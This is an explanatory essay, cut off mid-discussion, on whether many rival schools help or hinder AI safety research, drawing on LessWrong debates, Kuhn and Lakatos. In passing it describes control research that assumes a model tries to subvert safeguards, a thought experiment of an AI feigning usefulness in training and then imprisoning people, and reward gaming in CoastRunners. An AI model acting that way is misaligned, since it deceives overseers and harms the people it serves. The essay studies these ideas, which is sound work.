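# Do Many Schools of Thought Help or Hinder AI Safety Research?

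## What are schools of thought and research scenes, and which exist in AI safety?

AI safety is research intended to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing large, unintended harms. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. AI safety researchers work in several communities with different assumptions about how dangerous AI is, how soon it will match human abilities and which research can help. Researchers disagree about whether having many such communities is good for the field.

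Users of LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this debate, disagree about whether more schools of thought would help. In 2025 Aidan O'Gara wrote in *aog's Shortform* that Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, deserved credit for creating its own intellectual culture. He found opinions on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system able to do any intellectual work that a person can do) suspiciously alike, as if people had picked them up from friends and popular posts. He wanted more groups with different starting points. One commenter replied that they had once leaned the same way, but now thought some schools of thought "just end up muddying the waters".

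The two were closer than that phrase suggests. The commenter praised much of Epoch's research and was glad the group existed. The complaint was about the essays of Matthew Barnett, who had written the most in public about the ideas O'Gara had in mind. O'Gara was not a complete outsider, since he makes grants for AI safety at Longview Philanthropy, and The Org's professional profile *Aidan O'Gara* lists contract research for Epoch among his earlier jobs.

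### Scenes, schools, agendas and employers

O'Gara calls such a group an intellectual scene. It centres on a set of complementary ideas, each of which makes more sense if the others are accepted. For example, someone who expects AI to advance slowly will see less need for emergency regulation and more danger in rules that come too early. A few key thinkers produce many of the new ideas, and a broader group accepts them, develops them and acts on them. Most scenes have physical or online meeting places, though O'Gara allows that a scene can exist as a social network without a hub. Some professionalise, so that people can work on the ideas full time. Members feel little pressure to defer to outsiders who do not share their background assumptions, and O'Gara expects this to let them think more freely.

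One meeting place is Constellation, an organisation in Berkeley, California. It runs weekly seminars with guest speakers on technical research, governance and security. It also runs workshops, such as a day of talks for industry professionals in November 2025.

A group can fit the definition of a scene even if its ideas are false, because the definition only covers how members come to hold and develop their views. O'Gara also applies it to effective altruism, the conservative legal movement, new atheism and progress studies, and few readers will think that all of these are right.

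A research scene is easy to confuse with a school of thought, a research agenda or an employer. A school of thought is a set of researchers who share basic assumptions about a subject and about what counts as good work on it. A scene is a school together with its social setting, including its meeting places, jobs and call to action. A research agenda is the problems and methods that a person or group plans to pursue. One school may have several agendas, and people with quite different assumptions may work on the same one. An employer pays researchers' salaries, but its staff need not agree with one another or with its management.

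The best overview of research agendas is an annual survey, whose third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), appeared in December 2025. Its *Methodology* page describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations and can be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas have a clear identity, such as Anthropic's attempt to trace the circuits inside its models. Others have no leader, and the researchers working on them are hardly aware that they share an agenda. The survey's team divided about 70 agendas among its members, but the field has fewer schools than that, because many of these agendas rest on the same assumptions and differ only in technique.

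### A pre-paradigmatic field

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word paradigm for the achievements, problems and standards that a scientific community shares. A field is pre-paradigmatic while it has not yet agreed on its problems, methods or standards. Kuhn thought such fields normally contain rival schools, each of which tends to start again from the foundations. Researchers have long called AI safety pre-paradigmatic, and recent evidence supports them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a study of how organisations identify, evaluate and reduce the risks of the most advanced AI, finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the pace of technological change. Risk management is a comparatively practical subject, and agreement is presumably harder to reach on how to align systems that nobody has yet built. The term "pre-paradigmatic"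 also suggests that a paradigm is coming, which is a hope rather than an established fact.

### The main scenes

O'Gara considered two clusters perhaps the most influential in the debate on AI risk. The first formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and LessWrong, and includes the company Conjecture and the campaign groups Control AI and Pause AI. Its members share a high "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The second cluster consists of Constellation, the research groups Redwood Research and METR, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its members practise prosaic alignment, which means studying existing models on the assumption that advanced AI will come from methods like today's.

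O'Gara also singled out David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, for the ideas behind Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The table also includes AI ethics, which is not on O'Gara's list and developed largely apart from the other four.

| Scene | Core assumptions | Typical work | Call to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and LessWrong cluster | Advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe on the present course | Agent foundations (mathematical and conceptual work on what goal-directed reasoning is); public argument and campaigning | Pause or stop AI development |
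| Prosaic researchers in and around the laboratories | Advanced AI will resemble today's models, and companies will go on building it | Safer training methods, tests of dangerous abilities, study of models' inner workings, protocols for containing untrustworthy models | Work with the companies to make the best of the current path |
| Epoch and Mechanize | AGI is a long way off and will arrive gradually; explosive economic growth follows eventually; alignment is likely to go well | Data and forecasts on AI trends (Epoch); technology to automate work (Mechanize) | Avoid overregulation and hostility towards China; take the possible rights of AI systems seriously |
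| Safeguarded AI | Developers can check an AI system's outputs against a formal model of the world and a formal statement of what is safe | World models, safety specifications, machine-checked proofs | Build a "gatekeeper" that lets only provably safe actions through |
| AI ethics | The most urgent harms are those that existing systems already do, and they depend on institutions as much as on technology | Audits for bias; studies of training data, labour and surveillance | Hold companies and governments to account now |

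A row in such a table makes a scene look more uniform than it is. O'Gara warned that most people within each of his two large clusters disagree on many important questions, and the prosaic row is a good example. Arb Research classes much of the companies' own work as "iterative alignment", which means nudging a model towards better behaviour by optimising its outputs. It lists the assumptions behind this work, including that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment and that a model will not easily deceive its trainers without having practised. Redwood is known for control, which starts from the opposite assumption and asks how people could still get useful work out of a model that is actively trying to subvert their safeguards. Control researchers adopt this assumption as a design standard, much as an engineer designs for the worst storm, and need not believe that the model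 really is hostile. The two groups share a view of what AI will look like and a willingness to work with the companies, but they plan for very different degrees of danger.

One commenter also questioned how distinct Epoch was, pointing out that its key ideas were not new and that it had combined positions in a new way on questions that came mostly from the MIRI and LessWrong cluster. That history is fair, but Epoch can still count as a scene under O'Gara's definition, which requires a set of ideas to support one another, not to be original. It does mean that several of the schools are still working on the same questions, while AI ethics researchers mostly study different ones.

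The longest dispute about boundaries was over how to group the AI labs. A member of Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that the team had its own scene, closest to Constellation's. Someone else thought DeepMind's safety researchers were at least as similar to the Constellation cluster as Anthropic's were, and added that Anthropic as a whole held very different beliefs and gave little credence to the risk of misaligned AI. The next suggestion was to count DeepMind, Constellation and Anthropic as three separate clusters. A commenter objected to separating DeepMind from Constellation, betting that people differed more within each group than the two groups differed from each other. O'Gara found that reasonable too, and said the clusters could be drawn more broadly or more finely.

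The bet includes a sensible test for any proposed boundary, but nobody in the thread had the data to apply it. The number of schools at the laboratories matters for the larger argument because someone who counts three will think the field is already diverse, while someone who counts one may worry that most of the field's staff and money follow a single set of assumptions.

### How far apart the schools are

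For the earlier study *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer at the research organisation FAR AI questioned 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven experts accepted, to some degree, the standard account in which a misaligned system seizes control of the world, while two explicitly rejected it. Other respondents worried more about extreme inequality, or about people and their institutions gradually losing power. The interviewer concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think.

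The answers about past mistakes varied even more. Some respondents thought the field had relied too much on theoretical argument or had been too insular. Some blamed it for contributing to a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and some blamed it for advocating an unhelpful pause. "Not enough independent thought" was another common theme, and O'Gara later made a similar complaint.

The interviewer did not raise every topic with every person, so "seven respondents" means at least seven, and the other ten did not necessarily disagree. A more serious limitation is that nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it. The sample therefore lacks views from one end of the debate and probably understates how far apart the schools are.

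The gap had not closed by the end of 2025. Arb Research collected the probabilities of AI doom that the leaders of five large AI companies had stated in public, which ranged from about zero to 25%. Their expected dates for fully automated AI research ranged from mid-2027 to as late as 2035. The editorial that accompanied the survey, *AI in 2025* (2025), reports that informed people disagreed about whether language models would lead to AGI, and even about what the year had achieved. The best-known voices agreed that AGI was between two and twenty years away, which is still a wide range.

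Effort is just as unevenly spread. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, between 10 and 100 on the family of agendas that includes Safeguarded AI, and between one and five on an attempt to derive safe AI from the brain's social instincts. The survey's website, also called *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), sorts agendas by the problems they might help to solve, using a list that Dalrymple drew up in 2023 and that the site labels the "orthodox" view. It matches 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values but only six to corrigibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist shutdown or correction. The matching is the team's best guess, and a researcher who rejects the orthodox list would not accept these counts as a measure of neglect.

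### How fast agendas change

The survey's categories have changed between editions. In 2024 its main division was between work on controlling models and work on understanding them, but by 2025 it was between methods that treat a model as a black box and methods that look inside. The 2025 edition added sections on training data, the character of models, and settings with many interacting AI systems. Tests of what models can do, known as evaluations or evals, had grown so much that they received a top-level section. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already observed in *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, an earlier collection of practitioners' remarks, that tests for dangerous capabilities had become a major focus of laboratories and governments.

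Research agendas can grow quickly, but they fade more slowly. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it behave badly in general, and within the year this "emergent misalignment" had its own entry, with 17 outputs, in the LessWrong edition of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features people can interpret, and gave that research lower priority. The same edition still lists 44 outputs under the heading for such work, more than for almost any other agenda. Its "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive has only two entries.

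Some of the apparent turnover comes from changes in how the survey was made. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the team attributes the increase to a more thorough search as well as to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. The team also chose to sort agendas less by their charismatic leaders and more by type of solution, so work can change category even if the researchers' views stay the same. The survey is also imprecise. The team spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from the company AE Studio found that the entry on its work listed three papers under titles that do not exist and cited a critique that appears never to have been written.

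Agendas also split for reasons that no survey can record. The 2025 edition closes with a passage by Abram Demski, who describes a decade in AI safety as a trend of divergence. In his account, research partners start with a common project and drift apart until a deep disagreement "in matters of taste" separates them. Then, one spring, his conversations with his usual colleagues changed, and it seemed to him that their separate explorations had brought them to a shared space.

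## Why might a group get further if it need not defend its assumptions?

O'Gara, who posts on LessWrong as aog, argues for new scenes in four steps:

1. People's views on AGI look correlated because many people pick them up from friends and popular writing instead of reasoning them out.
2. The ideas in a worldview make most sense together, so someone who meets one of them alone is likely to find it odd.
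3. Members of a scene already share the background and feel little pressure to defer to outsiders who do not.
4. They can therefore work out implications that they would otherwise have abandoned early, and some of these may fill holes in everyone else's thinking.

O'Gara claims only that these conditions make new ideas more likely, and leaves open whether the ideas will be true.

His clearest example is scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is better than its supervisors at a task. Suppose researchers want to compare two ways of using a language model to help produce rewards, the scores that steer another model's training. A critic might object that all such training will fail once AI surpasses people. The objection is serious, but it applies equally to both methods, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. If it comes up at every meeting, the researchers will never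 get to the comparison. O'Gara says researchers in this field like having places to talk where they do not have to defend the whole strategy each time against the charge that it is doomed.

O'Gara explains the frustration on both sides by inferential distance, the number of background steps a listener lacks before an argument can make sense to them. A commenter had called Matthew Barnett's essays strangely framed and rarely worth untangling, and O'Gara replied that outsiders sometimes feel the same way about effective altruism. He granted that the essays might instead be confusing because they were wrong. A reader who lacks the background cannot easily tell which explanation is correct, so inferential distance is a reason to delay judgement on an unfamiliar school but not evidence that the school is right.

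### Do people copy their views on AGI?

The first step is a claim about how people form beliefs, and there is little evidence for it. Someone in the thread complained that the claim seemed difficult to disprove. Another participant thought disproving it was easy, because people need only argue for their views in a way that stands up to scrutiny. That would show that they have good reasons now, but they could have learned those reasons from the same friends who taught them the views. Agreement alone also proves little, since people may agree because they have the same evidence, as chemists do about the atomic weight of chlorine.

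Clarke (2023) tested this more directly in *Deference on AI timelines*. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people they deferred to most about when advanced AI would arrive. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a detailed forecast. Clarke had expected fewer people to rely on their own judgement and less variety among the names. However, respondents chose to take part, and people with their own views may have been keener to do so. Clarke also suspected that some of the less prominent people on the list were deferring to the prominent ones, in which case the tallies understate how much people defer.

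This kind of deference does damage when it is hidden. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2040, and a second privately expects it in 2060 but reports 2050 out of respect for the first. A third person who averages the two reports gets 2045, unknowingly giving the first forecaster's view three times the weight of the second's. In *Broad Timelines*, a forecaster describes stating probabilities close to their independent view to avoid such "deference cascades". The same forecaster admits that an independent view is hard to separate from deference, because their own view came from talking to many people.

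*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends an easier solution to this problem than starting a new scene. People without time to form their own view should say whose view they are repeating. This stops readers from counting one opinion several times, but it does not produce new opinions. A footnote to the same post adds that people should do serious work on various assumptions about timelines, which in practice will often mean different groups working on different assumptions. That reason for having several schools would hold even if everyone had formed their views independently. It is close to the argument for spreading bets across approaches, and it means O'Gara's conclusion depends less on his first step than it seems to.

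Independence has its own risks. *Disciplined iconoclasm* compares received opinion to the stock market, which is wrong all the time and still very hard to beat. Would-be dissenters may spot errors in received opinion but make worse ones themselves. This is compatible with O'Gara's argument, which calls for a better supply of ideas and does not promise that any given dissenter will be right. But it does mean that most new scenes will probably be wrong where they differ from everyone else, so their value has to come from the few that are right.

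### Kuhn on settled foundations

The idea that researchers get further when they stop arguing about first principles is older than AI safety. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "normal science" to mean research built on past achievements that a community accepts as its foundation. He wrote that students of light had no such foundation before Newton, so each writer felt forced to build the subject from scratch and wrote as much to argue with rival schools as to explain nature. Kuhn considered these writers scientists but thought their combined work was something less than science.

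His fullest example is electricity, which in the first half of the eighteenth century had almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the production of charge by rubbing to be the basic facts. It treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. A second group gave attraction and repulsion equal standing but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. The third group started from conduction. It thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, and had trouble explaining many of the attractions and repulsions that the others had studied.

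The fluid theory suggested an experiment that the other theories did not: if electricity is a fluid, it might be possible to bottle it. Several of the theory's supporters tried, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would ever have found it. Benjamin Franklin worked on explaining the jar almost from the start of his electrical research, and his success became the most effective argument for his version of the fluid theory. The theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but most of the next generation adopted it because it did better than its rivals.

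Between 1740 and 1780, electrical researchers became able to take the foundations of their field for granted, and they built special equipment to study a few chosen phenomena in much more detail. Kuhn attributes this change to the end of the debate between schools, which also ended the "constant reiteration of fundamentals", and to scientists' confidence that they were on the right track, which encouraged them to take on more precise and demanding work. Researchers who held on to older theories lost their audience. According to Franklin, the Abbé Nollet, once the most influential electrical researcher in continental Europe, lived to see his school reduced to himself and one pupil.

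This history supports O'Gara only in part. The fluid school did what he hopes for: its members pursued an idea despite known evidence against it and found something the other schools would probably have missed. But the larger gain came later, after one school had replaced the others. Kuhn says the shared paradigm did for all electricians what the fluid theory had done for one group, and did it far more effectively. One could reasonably conclude that AI safety needs fewer schools.

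The problem with that reading is timing. Electricians could not have agreed on Franklin's theory before someone had invented the Leyden jar and explained it. If they had forced an agreement in 1735, they might well have chosen a theory that neglected conduction. Kuhn's account therefore favours several schools while a field is immature, and a single school after some achievement has won wide agreement. AI safety has no achievement that is so widely accepted. Kuhn also focuses on the school that won, so the case cannot show how often a school that ignores awkward evidence gains nothing by doing so.

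One of his footnotes complicates this. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity was two fluids rather than one, and electricians disagreed about this for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and both sides kept using Franklin's results. People can leave even a basic question open if the answer would not change their work. Most disputes in AI safety are harder to leave open. For example, someone who decides that scalable oversight cannot work has a reason to stop researching it.

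In a later chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn writes that a paradigm has another benefit, which is that it picks out problems researchers can assume have solutions. He contrasts these with urgent problems that may have no solution, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, and with a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. Scalable oversight researchers make a similar assumption when they set aside the question of whether their approach is doomed. This gives them a definite problem to work on, but that problem may still have no solution.

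### Lakatos and the hard core

Kuhn's picture alarmed the followers of Karl Popper, a philosopher who held that honest scientists say in advance what would make them give up a theory. Lakatos (1968) wrote in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that Popper saw criticism as the heart of science and commitment as "an outright crime", whereas Kuhn thought progress began when criticism gave way to commitment. The argument continued in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a collection edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) that includes Popper's chapter "Normal Science and its Dangers".

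Imre Lakatos looked for a position between the two. His unit was the research programme, a series of theories with a common core. *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* divides a programme into two parts. The hard core consists of the claims that its members have decided not to give up, which for Newton's followers were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core lies a "protective belt" of auxiliary claims, for example about which planets exist and how telescopes work. When a prediction fails, it follows only that something in the core or the belt is false. The programme's members agree to look for the fault in the belt.

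Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet. It strays slightly from its predicted path, and a Newtonian suggests that an unseen smaller planet is pulling on it. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing, so the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet. A satellite fails to detect the cloud, and the Newtonian blames the satellite's instruments. No one ever questions the law of gravitation. Each suggestion produces a new prediction that someone can check, and any of them might lead to a discovery, even though the Newtonian looks stubborn. Even Popper conceded that scientists who drop a theory at the first difficulty will never find out how strong it was.

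A programme also needs a plan for what to do next, which Lakatos calls its positive heuristic. Newton started with one point-like planet circling a fixed sun. He then let the sun move, added more planets, gave them size, set them spinning and let them pull on one another. With this plan, he knew which simplification to remove next and did not have to pursue every observation that disagreed with the current version of his model. O'Gara's "complementary ideas" similarly give members a list of next questions as well as a set of things to leave alone.

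Lakatos and Kuhn disagree about whether a field should have rival theories. Lakatos thought no experiment could overthrow a theory until a better one existed, so scientists should develop alternatives before the accepted theory fails. His view supports O'Gara more than Kuhn's does. He also recognised that a group could keep blaming its failures on the protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, and proposed a test of whether a programme was still making progress.

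### Setting aside, believing and staying apart

O'Gara's argument conflates three practices. A group can stop debating an assumption for the length of a project, its members can believe the assumption, or they can avoid people who reject it. A group may do all three at once, but it does not have to do so to get the benefits.

A group can save time by agreeing not to debate an assumption, even if its members doubt it. Researchers at a scalable oversight workshop can agree not to discuss whether the approach is doomed, whatever they privately think of its odds. Control researchers already work this way when they plan for a hostile model. Newton used a first model that he must have known was false, because his own third law ruled out a sun that stayed fixed while it pulled on a planet. Lakatos cites the philosopher John Watkins for the general point that a person may reject a doctrine as a statement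 of fact and still follow it as a guide to research.

Belief also helps people persist. Kuhn's second reason for the electricians' success was confidence, and it is hard to spend ten years on an idea one thinks is probably wrong. Some people manage it because the idea would be very valuable if it worked, but most probably need more conviction. But people who believe in an idea are also poor judges of when to stop working on it.

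Niels Bohr's model of the atom shows how easily setting a problem aside can turn into accepting it. In 1913 Bohr knew that his model contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism, but he developed it anyway. Lakatos thought this was reasonable, provided that physicists went on treating the contradiction as a problem. But he suspected that success later misled Bohr into thinking that physicists should simply get used to such contradictions. A scene is especially prone to this change because it offers jobs and a call to action. Someone who has assumed for a month that AGI is decades away can drop the idea more easily than someone who has founded a company on it.

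A group that need not defend its assumptions gains almost nothing more by avoiding critics. The electricians disagreed about fundamentals, yet most of them read one another's work. The followers of the chemist William Prout show what a group can lose when it needs help from outside. In 1815 Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, and his followers blamed impure samples. They kept improving the methods of purification, but some weights still didn't fit. In 1860 one leading chemist, Jean Stas, gave up on the idea, while another, Jean Charles Galissard de Marignac, replied that faulty methods could still explain the differences.

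The real obstacle was everyone's assumption that chemistry could separate any two pure elements. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school showed that atoms of different weights can behave identically in every chemical reaction, so only physical methods can separate them. Lakatos notes that this was a by-product of a distant research programme. Without that stimulus, Prout's followers never thought of trying a powerful centrifuge. Their tenacity kept the idea alive for a century, but people working on something else supplied the solution. Lakatos admits that he tidied the history. In his version, Prout knew about the anomalies and set them aside, whereas the real Prout denied there were any and insisted that chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36.

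The best argument for some separation is that a junior researcher who meets eminent sceptics every day may tone down an unusual view under social pressure before developing it. But people can hear criticism without deferring to it. O'Gara observed that members of Epoch's scene did not seem to mind much that many others, including him, disagreed with them. Some of those members also publish their views where critics can reply.

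Long separation also makes later criticism harder to use. A commenter in the thread cited the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that rival traditions begin by judging each other only in their own terms. They can resolve a conflict only after someone learns to understand the rival in the rival's terms, which takes empathy and insight. The commenter thought LessWrong had become such a tradition, and that its members found even well-informed criticism mostly irrelevant. Another user answered that ignoring criticism of one's methods would be a huge problem, and asked which critiques the commenter had in mind. A group that wants O'Gara's benefits therefore needs some meetings where it doesn't debate fundamentals and others where informed opponents can challenge them.

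### Where new assumptions come from

A related proposal is that newcomers should sometimes think about AI risk before they read the existing case for it. Its author had noticed that AI safety people tended to treat outsiders as not worth talking to until they had absorbed the basics, roughly Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. People who start from the same few texts may all make the same mistakes. As an example, the author cited Ben Garfinkel's argument that the classic case for a sudden leap in AI blurred together two events, a jump to AGI and a jump from AGI to systems far beyond human ability. In his view, people had assumed the first jump when arguing for the second, which made a catastrophic leap look more likely than it should have.

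The author suggested asking economists, philosophers, evolutionary biologists or machine learning specialists to work through the problem without first teaching them the field's concepts. The author acknowledged that people without shared concepts find it harder to talk to one another, that few outsiders' objections are interesting because many have obvious flaws or well-known answers, and that newcomers would spend much of their time rediscovering old results. The author also conceded that most sciences do not work like this and seem better for it. Nobody teaches mathematics, for example, by explaining basic algebra and then asking students to derive the rest. But the author argued that AI safety is much younger than physics or biology, has fewer testable facts, and often advances when someone simply describes a possibility that others have missed.

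Researchers who replied doubted that the field was so uniform. One had started work on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, and brought an intuition for numerical algorithms and for how methods behave when they contain small errors. This person thought that most of the classic arguments had flaws that were not hard to fix. They had also learned a great deal from colleagues from the start and had never spent a long period thinking alone. In this one case, the fresh perspective came from different training and remained despite early contact with the existing arguments. A modest version of the proposal would recruit from more disciplines and ask each newcomer to write down a first analysis before starting on the reading list.

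The newcomer proposal conflicts with part of O'Gara's argument. He approvingly gave the example of LessWrong, which avoids repeating itself by encouraging people to read its foundational material before they post. The proposal's author objected to that kind of entry requirement. More scenes would vary the assumptions across the field, but each new scene would have its own reading list, and its recruits would be no more likely to notice or question the assumptions behind it.

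The bluntest objection in O'Gara's thread was to founding new scenes at all. One commenter wrote "Absolutely not" and wanted much better ways of discovering niche ideas "that only isolated people talk about". On this view, the field already has many or all of the ideas it needs but lacks a way of noticing them. O'Gara would presumably reply that most people cannot develop a useful worldview on their own, so there will be few finished ones to discover. Neither offered evidence about how many good ideas isolated people have.

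The two remedies work at different stages. A search can find a promising idea, but developing it usually takes several people who accept enough of it to work on the details. O'Gara admired Dalrymple for creating opportunities for such work around Safeguarded AI. A search takes fewer resources than a new scene and nobody's career depends on the answer, which is a good reason to try it first. But it depends on readers who will take an unfamiliar idea seriously before they share its assumptions, and who can distinguish it from the many outside objections that the field has already answered.

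## How could more schools make the field worse?

A school can publish good research and still leave its readers more confused than before. A commenter, whom another participant called Chris, told O'Gara that some schools muddy the waters and made this complaint about Matthew Barnett's essays. O'Gara, posting as aog, replied that outsiders say much the same about effective altruism and about rationalism, the LessWrong community's approach to clear thinking. The reply is a fair warning against dismissing a school because it seems odd, but it doesn't show that the confusion is harmless, since those two movements may confuse people too.

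Chris was not certain of the complaint. As Chris came to dislike the essays, they read fewer and read them less closely. Further reading might have changed their mind, since they generally grew more sympathetic to a writer the more they read. If other readers are similar, a strange framing also drives away the people who might have sorted out the confusion. Chris said they would prefer essays with more data and less interpretation.

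All this concerns one writer. The complaint counts against having many schools only if many schools do some harm that a few would not. This could happen in at least four ways.

### One term, several meanings

Schools can confuse each other by using the same words differently. The clearest example is inner and outer alignment. Developers train most modern AI systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems to score better. Outer alignment means that the scoring rule rewards what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues what the rule rewards.

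Two video games show the difference between outer and inner failures. In CoastRunners, designers rewarded a boat for hitting targets, and it circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. This was an outer failure because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. In CoinRun, a program learned to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the far end. The reward was right, but the program had learned a different goal, so this was an inner failure.

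Most cases are less clear. A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, compared four approaches to inner alignment and found that they also differed on outer alignment.

| Approach | Treatment of outer alignment | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic (Evan Hubinger) | A scoring rule is outer aligned if a model that trained perfectly on it, with unlimited data, would do what people want | Separates faults in the rule from faults in the model | Nobody can test a model under those conditions |
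| Empirical | Researchers study how the trained system behaves and do not judge the scoring rule on its own | Allows experiments | Does not explain why a system misbehaves, which makes deception harder to address |
| "True names" (John Wentworth) | The task is to point a system reliably at what people value, which depends on its data and prior expectations as well as the rule | Directs attention to what values and agents are | Blurs the line between inner and outer problems |
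| Environmental stakes (Paul Christiano) | Researchers replace the term with "low-stakes" alignment, which assumes that no small number of decisions can do much harm | Gives theorists a clean problem to work on | Real decisions can have high stakes |

These differences come from real disagreements, which the contributor traced to the questions of how precise a theory of rational agency can be and whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. People have reason to define alignment in terms of a model's mechanisms if they expect to find goals inside it, and by its behaviour if they doubt this.

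The terms confuse specialists too. One researcher gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a quiz with two stories. In the first, programmers train an AI to write changes to software and reward it for each one they accept. They judge every change correctly during training. After deployment, the AI imprisons people and makes them approve useless changes all day. The second story is the same, except that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code only to win the programmers' trust.

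Most of the researchers called the first story an outer failure, and almost all called the second an inner failure. But the second story is the first with more information, so if the second is clearly an inner failure, the first cannot clearly be an outer one.

The right answer depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful code, the programmers made no mistake and both stories are inner failures. If it means rewarding only useful code that the AI wrote for the right reasons, the second story is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded a trick. The quiz was small and informal, and the researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. One reader defended the majority's answers, saying the first story was ambiguous but much more likely to be an outer failure.

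Other writers give outer and inner alignment further meanings. *Outer vs inner misalignment* sorts failures by whether their main cause is incorrect rewards in training or the tendencies that determine how a system extends its training to new situations. In *Types and degrees of alignment*, outer alignment concerns what a system outputs and inner alignment concerns what it wants. *Is alignment even falsifiable* begins by warning that it uses both terms quite differently from the technical literature. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Outer alignment*, even experienced researchers often cannot tell the two kinds of failure apart.

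Some of this confusion has other causes, which could also affect people who belong to the same school. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* argues that people first used the terms for AGI, where the scoring rule has to cover everything people value, and then applied them to narrower systems. For a system that only answers questions, a rule that rewards correct answers looks complete. If that system kidnaps people so that they will ask it easy questions, one person may blame the rule for not forbidding kidnapping, while another blames the training for not teaching the system to avoid it. A reply to the post added that some people use the terms for ways AI could go wrong, and others for steps in a plan to make it safe. The two don't always match, since control researchers, for instance, try to protect people from a system with bad inner goals without first fixing those goals.

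The best reply to this objection is that different definitions suit different work, and writers can remove much of the confusion by explaining what they mean. The quiz's author suggested dropping both terms and directly discussing things like the quality of feedback and the range of training data. One reader agreed that the field might need to abandon the distinction, but thought that trying to divide the problem had given researchers new ways to think about it. Meanwhile, the confusion still causes problems. Separate vocabularies can also hide duplicated work, which critics say happens in research on the inner workings of models.

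### Outsiders who stop engaging

In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI explained why he no longer spent much time trying to settle old disagreements with other leading researchers. A commenter thought the same reasoning explained why many machine learning engineers ignore arguments that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. From a distance, the engineers see people who have disagreed about basic matters for years, and many theories but few concrete predictions that differ from what everyone already expected. They also see a field that will carry on however well someone criticises any one part of it. The commenter thought an engineer could reasonably take this as evidence that the field's reasoning was flawed.

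Someone disputed the last point, saying that a good enough argument that AGI will have human-friendly values by default would make MIRI throw a party and close. Another participant doubted that MIRI would close, because less advanced AI might kill people before a friendly AGI could prevent it. This exchange partly supports the critic, because an engineer can't easily tell which argument is worth refuting if people would have other reasons to worry after losing a central one.

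Another reply was that alignment is not unusual, since scientists in every field are slow to change their minds. The critic answered that alignment was worse because its researchers had not agreed on what good work looks like. The critic also predicted that the field would eventually discard more than 80% of its output, but did not explain how they arrived at that figure. Someone else agreed that the standards were uncertain and suggested this was because researchers cannot test an extinction risk by experiment. They can rely on settled theory instead for asteroid impacts, but not for AI.

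The critic also gave the best answer to the objection. The case that AI is dangerous might not depend on the quality of alignment research. If so, the poor state of that research gives engineers a reason to help, though the critic was quite uncertain that the two could be separated. Public disagreement can also help outsiders. One participant had spoken to several newcomers who found that MIRI's published dialogues helped them understand why people in the field disagree.

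The critic had no data on why engineers stay away, and many engineers have joined the field. Arb Research found a large staff working on iterative alignment, the work most like ordinary machine learning, which suggests that long disputes did not prevent that work from growing. The objection is more plausible for conceptual research, where an outsider has fewer results to check.

### Too few people on each approach

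A new school needs researchers and money that an existing school might have used. If an approach needs a minimum number of people to make progress, a field with too many approaches could make little progress on any of them.

In *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (2026), Gunnar Zarncke looked for gaps of this kind. Two forum users had warned that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Zarncke doubted this at first, then wondered whether his own work counted. He listed the field's research agendas, divided its main difficulties into 11 open problems, and recorded which agendas had produced evidence on which problems.

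Four columns of his table were nearly empty. They covered whose values an AI should serve, whether an AI can trust a successor it cannot fully check, how AI systems might coordinate without communicating, and coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

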